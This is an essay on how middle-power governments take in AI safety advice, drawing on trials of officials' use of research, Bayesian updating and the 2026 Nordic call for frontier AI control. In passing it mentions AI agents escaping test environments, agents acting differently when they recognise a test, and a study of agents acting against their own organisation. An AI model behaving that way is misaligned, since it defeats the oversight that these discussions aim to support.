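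But national resilience is hard to separate from the oversight of development. A law requiring developers to report incidents like the Medicare breach would protect Australia, but it would also affect how an American company tests its unreleased models. An adviser who followed Leicht's division strictly might not know how to classify this law. Schwab and colleagues suggest a middle course. They accept that these countries cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think the countries can build practical systems to support international agreements, such as incident reporting, and close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an agreement.

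The choice between the two kinds of work may also be less sharp than Leicht claims. Someone who understands how agents escape from test environments can help a hospital defend itself and also help a diplomat prepare for a UN meeting. Money is harder to share, and a charity with four employees still has to decide what to work on.

Leicht also assumes that a government already has a technology strategy and someone to write it, so the advice fits some countries better than others. In Nigeria or Kenya, advisers may first have to get their officials into the meetings where others are setting the rules. There too, appeals to national interest will probably work better than warnings about human extinction, which can sound like somebody else's problem. Officials may respond more readily to the fear that local workers will lose their jobs while the profits go to San Francisco.

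### Joint action by middle powers

Leicht's critics argue that weak countries could become strong by acting together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, brought this idea to a wide audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said the old American-led order had collapsed and called on middle powers to unite, according to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026).

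Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, propose the most ambitious plan, a treaty to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Middle powers could start the treaty without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and software to countries outside the treaty and refuse to import AI services from them. If a country continued with dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research amounted to an imminent attack.

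The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a quarter of world output. But they have only about 9% of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India, or many other large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and these have very different interests.

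Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to constrain the superpowers, but he treats it as evidence that nobody can constrain them. He argues that each member would gain a lot by defecting and that there is no way to back out once the confrontation starts. Washington could also threaten the members one at a time. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but those would make governments more reluctant to join. Supporters also concede that the plan needs leaders who are already convinced of the danger, and nothing since January suggests that enough leaders are. In September, the leaders of some twenty countries called for tighter control of frontier models, but that is a much smaller step than agreeing to embargo the United States.

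A cheaper version would use the same kind of coalition to bargain for access. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj draws on an Economist article to list what the members could offer: Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Norwegian and Canadian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, yet this gave the Netherlands little power over Washington, which could retaliate in trade, finance and defence. The blogger concludes that one country's advantage is too fragile on its own, and that nobody has seriously tried to combine the advantages of several.

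He was answering a later essay in which Leicht estimated that building a frontier model outside the United States and China would cost about $500 billion over four years. Split between Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, that is a little under 0.4% of their combined output each year. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that they could afford it, but that he knew of no treasury that would pay for something so speculative and so exposed to American pressure. The bargaining coalition would face the same pressure but cost much less, so it makes sense to try it first.

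Leicht prefers individual deals with developers. A country would let a company build a data centre quickly, ideally within two years, and the company would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against export restrictions. Leicht considered the June shutdown irrelevant because the model Fable 5 had disappeared from the American market too, but Anthropic then gave its stronger Mythos models to American organisations first. This shows that a commercial contract would leave out the models that governments worry about most. It is consistent with Leicht's earlier statement that restricted models would require shared security standards as well as data centres.

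Other proposals differ on how far to depend on the United States. Chatham House describes one option in which a country commits fully to a superpower in return for access and protection. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers keep their economic and military leverage, such as factories, chips and nuclear deterrents. They would use it to get a guarantee that any future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. Forethought does not recommend that they build their own frontier models.

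There may not be much of a coalition to lead. One contributor to the German Marshall Fund's collection *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* denies that any "middle-powers movement" exists. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives, which suggests that some governments would rather keep their options open than pick a side, even that of other middle powers. Joint action on smaller matters, such as a common form for incident reports, looks more realistic. Countries could agree on one without making threats, and Leicht's objections would hardly apply.

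### Widening the choice or arguing for one

An official following this dispute needs to know what kind of adviser is talking. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in the decision. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one preferred option, while an honest broker tries to widen it, or at least to make all the options clear.

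Australia's plan for mandatory incident reports illustrates the difference. An arbiter would tell the minister that OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. An advocate might argue for a 72-hour deadline and supply a draft law. An honest broker would set out New York's 72-hour rule, Europe's range of two to fifteen days and the option of relying on voluntary reports, even if she thought the voluntary option foolish. She would explain what each would cost and which incidents it would miss.

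Pielke objected to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as though the science required it. He did not think advocacy itself was wrong. Democracies need people who argue for things, and a minister can allow for the bias of someone who states it openly. An expert who says "the evidence shows that we need a licensing law" may be relying on a finding, such as that agents escaped from a test, but her conclusion also depends on how much risk she will accept and what she thinks the law would cost.

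By this standard, Good Ancestors and Leicht are open advocates. The UN panel's brief on agents listed methods from aviation and nuclear power without choosing among them, which is close to honest brokering. The EU's scientific panel acts mostly as an arbiter, but an alert about a dangerous model would push the Commission towards action. Pielke thought a group with varied views could usually broker better than a single expert, who finds it hard to describe a disliked option fairly. This supports appointing councils that include some members who disagree with each other.

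A complete list of options is less helpful to a ministry with two people working on AI. Its staff may not have time to compare six reporting schemes, and a draft law from an advocate could be the only text they can use. In that case they should at least ask a second adviser, preferably one with different funders, what the draft leaves out.

Officials can often see who funds a group but not how it reached its conclusions, so funding affects trust. Good Ancestors does not want more than half its income to come from one donor, so each extra dollar from small donors lets it accept another dollar from its largest one. The limit gives some protection, though losing a donor who provides half the budget would still be a crisis. The charity says that Australia has few large philanthropists and that most international funders concentrate on the United States.

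Britain's AI Security Institute also paid for some of Good Ancestors' research on new AI risks. Some Australian officials will take this as a sign of quality, since the British institute knows the subject well. Others may ask why a charity with foreign government money is advising them on national policy. Disclosing the funding lets officials judge this for themselves. Domestic public money can also be a problem, because a research institute that hopes for another contract from a department may hesitate to criticise that department's guidance.

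Advocacy can also mislead officials about how much independent support a view has. Good Ancestors, a charity, coordinates with allies in public while it briefs officials in private. It reports that officials say they have heard "similar" ideas from other sources, and it treats this as a sign that its method works. But a minister's adviser who hears the same proposal from a union, a church group and a charity may count three independent opinions when all three took it from one briefing paper.

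## Experiments and surveys on how officials use research

An adviser who meets a minister may still not change what the minister does. Few studies have tested whether advice on AI changes what officials do, but researchers have run experiments on the same question in tax collection, child welfare and foreign aid. In the best of these, the researchers choose at random which officials receive the research. Any later differences between officials who received it and those who didn't are then probably due to the research and not to the kind of official who seeks it out.

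### From evidence to decision

The most direct test took place in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its late 2016 convention for recently elected mayors. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained how researchers measure a policy's effect, showed a template letter and presented the results of several trials, including one in Peru where a simple letter had raised compliance by 10%. Mayors who attended received a printed summary.

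Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% used such reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a likely range from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised the use of reminders by about four points. An organisation planning a seminar for officials can expect an effect closer to four points, because it cannot make them attend.

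The session probably worked at least partly by informing people. Mayors who attended later gave more accurate estimates of how well the reminder letters work, and so did their tax officials, which suggests the information spread inside the town hall. But Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that some mayors only learned that reminders existed, or that a bare recommendation would have worked just as well.

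Even when officials test a change themselves, they often don't adopt it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they deal with the public. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter asking people to pay overdue fines. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. The cities went on to use the new version in only 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

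The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had made things worse or had no effect. They adopted 38% of the changes in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials this gap could be due to chance. Forgetting does not seem to explain the low adoption rates, since city staff remembered the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered them.

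Whether a city had already been sending the letter before the trial predicted adoption. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had already been sending the letter, but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the words is easy. A new letter has no such routine, and most cities stopped sending it when the experiment ended. Two of the abandoned letters had raised the desired behaviour by more than 20 percentage points.

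The existing letters were not assigned at random, so officials may care more about the subjects they already write to people about. But the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that municipalities already sending some kind of reminder were more likely to be persuaded by the research, although they note that another model could also explain this. They estimate that the American cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

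For AI, this suggests adding advice to routines a government already has. A purchasing office that sends bidders a questionnaire can add a question about how the developer tested its model. A new approval process for AI would need its own staff and budget, and someone to defend it after the minister who wanted it leaves. But staff following an existing routine may treat something new as a familiar problem, as they did with the Medicare breach.

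### Written briefs and personal contact

Most organisations that want to influence officials write policy briefs, short documents that explain research in plain language. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, ran the first randomised trial of one. They emailed 75,000 people on development agencies' mailing lists, and about one percent responded, according to the World Economic Forum's *Do policy briefs change beliefs?* (2015). Participants read either an unrelated brief or one about nutrition, which reviewed the evidence on home gardens and on crops bred to contain more nutrients. The nutrition brief came in several versions, some of which added an opinion about what to do, with or without attributing it to a named authority.

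The brief did little to change strongly held beliefs, but it helped some readers who had no opinion form one that matched the evidence. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the study, also reports no evidence that prior beliefs changed. Adding an opinion or a famous name did not change what readers believed, but it did affect what they did afterwards. This is slightly worrying for a ministry, because a respected signature can get a document acted on without making the reader better informed.

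These readers were unusually receptive. Research to Action (2012) describes the more than 800 participants as self-selected, highly educated and interested in the topic. Busy officials would probably respond less. In the Brazilian experiment, the researchers emailed a link to their printed summary to invited mayors who had missed the session, and relatively few clicked on it. A good four-page brief may teach something to an official who has never thought about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but it probably won't change the mind of one who has already dismissed the idea.

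Personal contact with researchers looks more promising. In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a trial with 96 offices in the US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Their staff asked each office in the treatment group what it was working on in child and family policy, and matched it with researchers who knew the subject and were trained in how Congress works. The researchers then met the office's staff, and could write factsheets, give briefings or comment on draft bills if asked. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials.

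Over the next six months, 23.3% more of the treatment offices than of the control offices introduced a child or family bill that referred to research. Staff in the treatment offices also rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand problems. They did not rate it more highly for making specific policy decisions or for defending a position they already held.

The effect on bills is less impressive than it sounds, because the coders counted bills that called for a new study as well as bills that cited existing results, and neither kind is necessarily a better law. The trial also didn't measure whether any of the bills passed. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, an account by members of the team, describes the result slightly differently from the paper. It says that the legislators introduced 23% more bills referring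 to research, but the figure in the paper is about how many offices introduced at least one such bill.

Citations of research can also increase without more agreement about the facts. An analysis of American policy documents from 1995 to 2021, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, found that both parties cited more scientific papers over the period, but with very little overlap in which papers they cited. The congressional trial could not show whether an office changed its bill because of what it learned or only added a useful citation.

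Finally, the treatment combined an interview about the office's needs, the selection of suitable experts, training for those experts and several meetings, so the trial cannot show which part mattered. An AI safety institute that copied only the meetings might leave out the part that worked.

### How officials weigh new evidence

Before an official can act on a result sensibly, she has to decide how far it should change her mind. There is a standard answer. She starts with an estimate based on what she already knows, called a prior, and combines it with the new result according to how precise each one is. Precision here means one divided by the variance, and the variance is the square of the standard error:

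new estimate = (prior precision × prior estimate + precision of the result × result) ÷ (prior precision + precision of the result)

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, write the same rule in a form that is easier to use:

new estimate = prior estimate + k × (result − prior estimate)

where k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the result)

The number k is the weight the official should give the new evidence. If the result is very precise, k is close to 1 and she should more or less accept the result. She should hardly change her view when the result is very uncertain, because k is then close to 0.

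In this example with invented numbers, an official must decide whether to launch a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. From experience with similar systems, she expects it to get 20% of answers wrong, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the prior variance is 9. Her ministry will launch it only if she expects an error rate below 15%. In a test, 10% of its answers are wrong. Whether this brings her estimate below 15% depends on how many questions the testers asked.

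| | Test with 50 questions | Test with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Variance of the result | 10 × 90 ÷ 50 = 18 | 10 × 90 ÷ 500 = 1.8 |
| Weight on the result, k | 9 ÷ (9 + 18) = 0.33 | 9 ÷ (9 + 1.8) = 0.83 |
| New estimate | 20 − 0.33 × 10 = 16.7% | 20 − 0.83 × 10 = 11.7% |
| Decision | Wait, or test more | Launch |

An official who ignores the uncertainty reads "10% wrong" in both reports and launches the chatbot both times. Launching after the smaller test is a mistake, because the result is too weak to outweigh what she already knew. She would do better to ask for the chatbot to be tested on another few hundred questions.

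Officials give more weight to more precise studies, but not enough. Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment in Brazil, in which they showed 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, results from studies of different sizes on the effects of preschool programmes. A study from Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so the officials should have given it about eleven times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs. They gave it less than twice as much. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

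Vivalt and Coville studied 400 people, most of whom they met at workshops or at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, mainly the mid-level staff who brief ministers, and the rest were aid workers and researchers. Participants estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they expected, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals, and estimated again.

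Policymakers changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and seemed to pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals. The evidence for the second bias is weaker, because some of the estimates were not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would think the programme about 9% more effective than someone with neither would, and their range of plausible effects would be about 31% too narrow. Researchers showed much the same biases, so hiring more of them would not solve the problem. However, policymakers started out more optimistic and more confident than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

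The bias towards good news may not be universal, since Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it among Brazilian officials. If it applies to AI, it would be dangerous mainly when a test seems to show that a model is safe. A minister who wants to launch a service would accept a reassuring result too readily and discount a worrying one.

People also handled uncertainty better when they had to make a decision. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, and said they would carry out one participant's choice. Participants who saw wide confidence intervals for the cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to those payments and 5.7 points more to research. Waiting for more evidence is often the right response to a small test, and officials may be more likely to choose it if a briefing lists it as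 an option.

The way a report expresses uncertainty also matters. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, participants could pay for information that would help them make a better guess. They were willing to pay more for a result with a 99% confidence interval than for the identical result with a 95% interval, which shows that many of them did not understand the intervals. They came closer to the correct price when they saw the sample size instead. Online workers are not officials, but adding a sample size to a report takes little effort. A briefing on Claude Mythos Preview could include "three successes in ten attempts" next to the likely range of 11% to 60%, which would help readers who do not know how to interpret a range.

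Several other remedies have had some success in experiments that Vivalt and Coville review. These include letting officials discuss the evidence in groups, showing them the combined result of many studies, and training them in statistics.

### What officials say they want

Surveys of officials are much cheaper and far more common than trials, but their results conflict even on basic points. Beynon and colleagues describe one by the Overseas Development Institute and the news service SciDev.Net, in which 79% of respondents called policy briefs valuable. Critics objected that some of its questions were leading. In another survey, conducted across Africa, Latin America and Asia for a Canadian research funder, people working on national policy ranked briefs among the least useful sources. They preferred databases, full reports, in-person events and advice from individual experts.

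Even a well-designed survey of this kind measures what officials find useful, and a document can be useful without changing any decision. An official may find a brief clear and use it to explain a policy her minister had already chosen. In the congressional trial, by contrast, more offices put research into bills even though their staff did not say it had become more useful to them for making specific decisions.

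Officials seem to give better answers when asked about a particular failure. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff about 25 trials in which the new letter had worked but the city had not adopted it, and asked similar questions of 45 city officials who had not been involved. Both groups said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last. The answers are more believable because they fit what the cities did.

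Experts on government are not a reliable guide to what officials adopt either. DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and specialists in this kind of trial, to predict the results before they were published. The forecasters predicted the overall adoption rate fairly well, at 32%. But they expected existing letters to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, when the actual figure was 55, and they expected the strength of the evidence to matter much more than it did. Government workers came closer, but still predicted less than half of the true gap. Organisations that advise on AI should therefore be cautious about relying on their own sense of what persuades officials. They could instead record their recommendations and check a year later what happened.

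### Timing, contact, brevity, local relevance and a ready action

Guides to science advice often recommend the same few things, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Feature | Relevant evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Good timing | Successful programmes in Brazil and Congress were well timed, but neither trial varied the timing | Weak |
| Personal contact | A package built on meetings affected bills in Congress; a session in person affected policy in Brazil | Moderate |
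| Brevity | A short brief had little effect on firm beliefs; extra statistical detail made people respond more | Weak |
| Local relevance | Brazilian officials gave no extra weight to studies from poorer countries; American cities ignored most of their own trials | Weak, and partly against |
| A ready action | Cities adopted changes to existing letters far more often than new letters | Moderate, but not from a randomised comparison |

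Timing probably matters more than this table can show. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters about two months before they took office, when they were still deciding what to do. The congressional team began with whatever each office was already working on. No one has tested giving some officials the same advice a year later, so it is impossible to say how much of the success was due to timing.

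The finding on local relevance is weak evidence against local studies, because none of the studies came from Brazil. Officials could choose only between studies from the United States, Colombia and Jamaica, and some thought their municipality had more in common with the United States. They might have given a Brazilian study much more weight. A separate reason to test AI locally is that a chatbot may behave differently in Swahili, so advice based on foreign results may be wrong even if officials find those results just as persuasive.

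Brevity helps people start reading, and the session in Brazil was designed to avoid jargon and complicated tables. But people changed their estimates more when Vivalt and Coville gave them more detail about how the results were distributed. A sensible briefing would put the conclusion and suggested action on the first page and the test conditions on the second, where an adviser can find them.

The best practical case is for giving officials an action they can take right away. Mayors who attended the session saw a template letter and heard which phrases worked best. An AI safety institute could similarly send a ministry two sentences to paste into its next tender, along with the test result that justifies them. Officials could still refuse, but they would not have to work out a response themselves.

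### Applying the findings to AI

The trials mostly concern cheap policies whose effects researchers had already measured. A mayor who doubts that reminder letters work can look at the results of several experiments, send some letters and measure how much money they bring in. Many warnings about advanced AI concern events that are rare or have not happened yet, so officials have much less evidence by which to judge them.

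Rare harms are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose an institute runs an agent 300 times and it never breaks into an off-limits system. With no failures, the upper end of the likely range for the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, or 1% in this case. A government that used the agent 10,000 times a month could still face up to 100 break-ins a month. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the institute would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, and even those runs would be weak evidence if the agent behaved differently because it recognised the test.

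For future harms, there may be no runs to count, so officials who apply the formula will end up close to their original views. Two ministers who start far apart on whether humans could lose control of AI will still disagree after reading the same report, and both may be reasoning correctly. A better summary will not settle their disagreement, so an adviser can help more by looking for measures that both would accept, such as faster repair of known software flaws.

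Confidential evidence is harder to weigh, because an official cannot calculate k without knowing how precise a result is, and a secret briefing may tell her only that testers found something "concerning". She then has to judge her briefers instead of the evidence. None of these experiments tested that situation. In Brazil, the research was public and came from a trusted association and well-known universities. Institutes could help by stating the number of attempts and the likely range even when they withhold the method of attack, much as Canada's guidance for evaluators suggests.

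Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Hjort and colleagues waited up to two years to see whether mayors had acted, and the research on reminder letters was still valid. Over the same period, the model underlying a ministry's chatbot might have changed several times. A slow process that worked well for tax letters could deliver accurate advice about a model that is no longer in use.

Mayors also control their own tax letters, whereas a government without a frontier developer cannot change how an American company trains its models. The trials are therefore a better guide to decisions that such a government can make alone, such as what to buy and which safeguards to demand in a contract. They offer little evidence on how to persuade a foreign ministry to join a treaty. Governments also differ in their capacity to use research. Beynon and colleagues cite work by Fred Carden, who found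 that it is harder for research to influence policy in developing countries, partly because staff leave more often and few organisations bring research to officials.

All of these studies also count the use of research as a success, which is reasonable when the research is sound. But an adviser on AI may be persuasive and wrong. A personal meeting, a ready-made draft or a well-known signature would help a mistaken warning as much as a correct one.

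An inexpensive experiment could reduce some of this uncertainty. In a country with hundreds of municipalities, the government could give a randomly chosen half a set of AI questions to add to their existing purchasing forms, and give the other half the same advice as a separate brief. A year later, it could read the contracts to see which group had asked the questions and whether the answers had changed what anyone bought.

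## Briefings, demonstrations and exercises on AI risk

There appear to be no controlled studies of briefings on AI risk, so nobody knows how much they change what officials do. The direct evidence consists of one company's interviews with officials, a campaigner's account of his own meetings, organisers' attendance figures, and requests in governments' own documents. Most of it comes from people who give the briefings or who already cared about the subject.

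### OpenAI's interviews with officials

In 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's policy researchers were comparing how officials in seven countries saw the risks of AI. They picked the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands, which all matter, or could come to matter, to the supply of chips. The researchers started with national strategy documents, but these covered risk so unevenly that comparing them would have taken a lot of guesswork, so they decided to ask officials the same questions directly.

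One of the interviews is public because Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, publishes transcripts of such meetings. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, Chahal said that Britain was the only country whose policy documents had discussed long-term existential risks. Chahal hoped to have initial findings by December. The plan was to share them within OpenAI, with the people who had helped, and with some outside researchers, but Chahal warned that OpenAI might not publish them, partly because of confidentiality clauses. They do not seem to have been published since. If the study went ahead, OpenAI learned how officials in seven countries think about AI risk, but most other governments did not receive the findings.

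Tang thought that risk reports had no "operational feeling" for policymakers whose government had never trained a model. Tang also wanted research that would help governments set budgets, since "nobody can budget infinite resources on an infinite range of unknown unknowns". Taiwan was about to hold an election, so it was concentrating on fake media that could distort the campaign. Other democracies vote at different times, so they don't feel the same urgency at the same time. A short list of dangers that every country should expect within a couple of years would make it easier for them to pool resources.

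Tang was an unusual official, having worked on Apple's assistant Siri for six years, signed a public statement on extinction risk and set aside a fifth of the working week for AI safety. The interview is good evidence of what a well-informed minister still lacked, but it provides little evidence about officials who have never thought about the subject.

### A campaigner's model of engagement

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French centre CeSIA, thinks most senior officials are in that second group. He describes engagement as a funnel that each policymaker moves through in stages. At Level 0, the official has at least had a conversation about the most serious risks, such as losing control of AI. He places about three members of the US Congress at Level 3, citing senators who introduced bills on the subject. He treats political will as the sum of these positions across the 100 to 1,000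 people whose beliefs decide policy.

He estimates, from two years of meetings, that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0, and that his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below that level. He expects one meeting to achieve almost nothing, partly because trials of doorstep conversations with voters found only small changes in attitude. He argues that officials need to hear the same message several times from different people.

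These are a practitioner's observations. Segerie does not say how many meetings he counted or how he decided what level somebody had reached, and nobody else checked his judgement. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his organisation would benefit if funders agreed with him. He sees only officials who agree to meet him or who attend the same events. This sample could be biased in either direction, because people who already understand the risks may not need a meeting and people who think the subject is nonsense may refuse one. His experience is mostly of European and international institutions, so it is a poor guide to ministries in Nairobi or Lima.

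The American policy writer Dean Ball explains the silence differently. According to Segerie, Ball concluded after the New Delhi summit that many policymakers have heard about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) but choose to dismiss it because they associate the term with an American imperial project. More introductory conversations would do little for those officials, but a messenger with no ties to American companies might help.

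Segerie also looked at organisations' written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes the Dialogue's July 2026 session as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. Of the 1,534 submissions, fewer than 1% explicitly discussed threats to human survival, and about 7% raised loss of control more broadly. The count for human survival relied on exact phrases, so it would have missed submissions that used other words.

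If a submission doesn't mention a risk, that is weak evidence that its writers don't know about it. Segerie says about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for AI red lines, sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. He thinks this is a mistake because it leaves officials unaware of the problem. He wants advocates to agree on a few shared demands, though officials might then mistake a coordinated message for independent opinions.

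### Four ways to inform officials

**A short briefing.** ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposed superintelligence treaty, has a standard plan for approaching legislators. According to Segerie, one staff member, Samuel Buteau, followed it in Canada's parliament, where a cross-party group of members signed a public statement at his request. Segerie also credits him with setting off a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The signatures can be counted, but the hearings might have happened without him, since AI was in the news all year. Neither outcome shows what the members understood or whether they voted differently afterwards.

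Companies brief officials far more often than campaigners do. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission staff in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A trial that compared a safety briefing with no briefing would therefore not reflect the usual situation, in which an official has already heard the developer's version.

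Taiwan's science council was training an open-source model called TAIDE, which Tang's ministry helped to evaluate and certify. The government deployed TAIDE internally, so staff could work with it themselves and the government could compare it with OpenAI's GPT-4. Staff could also try new privacy methods, such as encrypting a question so that the model's owner cannot read it. Tang argued that a government cannot demand such a method from a foreign developer until it has tested whether the method works. The ministry was also setting up an evaluation centre, though Tang did not say that the work on TAIDE had led to it. Tang's account is the only evidence that officials benefited, because the tests measured the models and not the officials.

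Showing officials that a model is dangerous may have a narrower effect than showing them how a model works, as TAIDE did. Segerie found that the news about Claude Mythos Preview helped him in meetings with ministers' staff, but only on cyber attacks. People did not ask about other dangers, and some asked whether it was all hype. He now shows every audience a study in which AI agents act against the organisation they work for, which he considers the best evidence for policymakers that frontier models could be dangerously misaligned. Nobody has tested whether the study persuades policymakers, or whether they understand how artificial the experiment was.

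In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry had to decide how to respond to a simulated security incident in an AI system and what to tell each other. The agency used the lessons in a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, published in January 2025. This example comes from a country with frontier AI developers, and no published result shows whether the participants handled a later incident any better. An exercise could still reveal practical faults that a lecture would not, such as the unwatched inbox in the Medicare case.

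Peter Wallich, a former adviser at Britain's AISI, developed a course there with a colleague to give civil servants a basic understanding of frontier AI. He told GovInsider that demand was high and that the course had reached over 400 people (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). The article mentions no assessment of what they learned or did afterwards.

Some of the subject matter would be easy to test. Wallich's interview covers what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", the combination in one system of access to sensitive data, input from untrusted sources and the ability to act on other systems. An official who remembers those three conditions can check a tender for them without knowing how a model works. Wallich also warns that slow security clearance keeps some experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge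 in classified settings. An open course can include those experts, but only if it avoids secret material.

### What leaders asked for in September 2026

Governments ask for very little briefing or training in their own documents. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and none represented a state that hosts frontier AI developers. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

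They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region can draw on scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

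The second request matters most to a country like Kenya, but it is vague. The leaders did not say who would pay, which evaluators count as trusted, or whether access includes confidential results and unreleased models. A rich country could claim to have complied by sending Kenya a report that is already public. The first request might not help Kenya either, because evaluators with full access to a model may still share their findings only with the developer and their own government.

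### Who advised the leaders

Neither the call nor the Finnish announcement names an adviser. The announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), refers to recent warnings from researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies. Støre gave a similar reason to the Norwegian newspaper VG, saying he was responding to concerns from company representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

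Støre had reacted quickly. In early September the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger warned publicly about the speed of development. He put the chance of AI killing humanity by the end of the decade above 10%, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. By 16 September Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). The call came out five days later.

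Public statements by insiders and the summer's incidents of escaped AI agents therefore seem to have influenced the leaders' call more than any known briefing did. But briefings are usually private, so their absence from the record proves little. Støre had also had some earlier contact with researchers. In the Norwegian Government's *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, he thanked a visiting professor for "bringing us knowledge". That contact may have made him more likely to take the September warnings seriously, but it does not show that the professor advised on the call. The UN's scientific panel published its brief on loss of control on the same day as the call, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General welcomed both together. There is no public evidence that the panel helped write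 the call.

The episode partly contradicts Segerie, who had argued before the summer's incidents became public that alarming events would probably not be clear enough to move decision-makers in time. More than twenty leaders acted within weeks. But he also expected any reaction to fall short of the danger, and the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Hindustan Times (2026) adds that the call is not binding and leaves the capability thresholds undefined.

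Even Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister of Norway, one of the two founding governments, was modest about the call. Asked what a call changes, in an interview quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report on the launch, he conceded the point. But he said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic tool while a few companies in a few countries held the research frontier.

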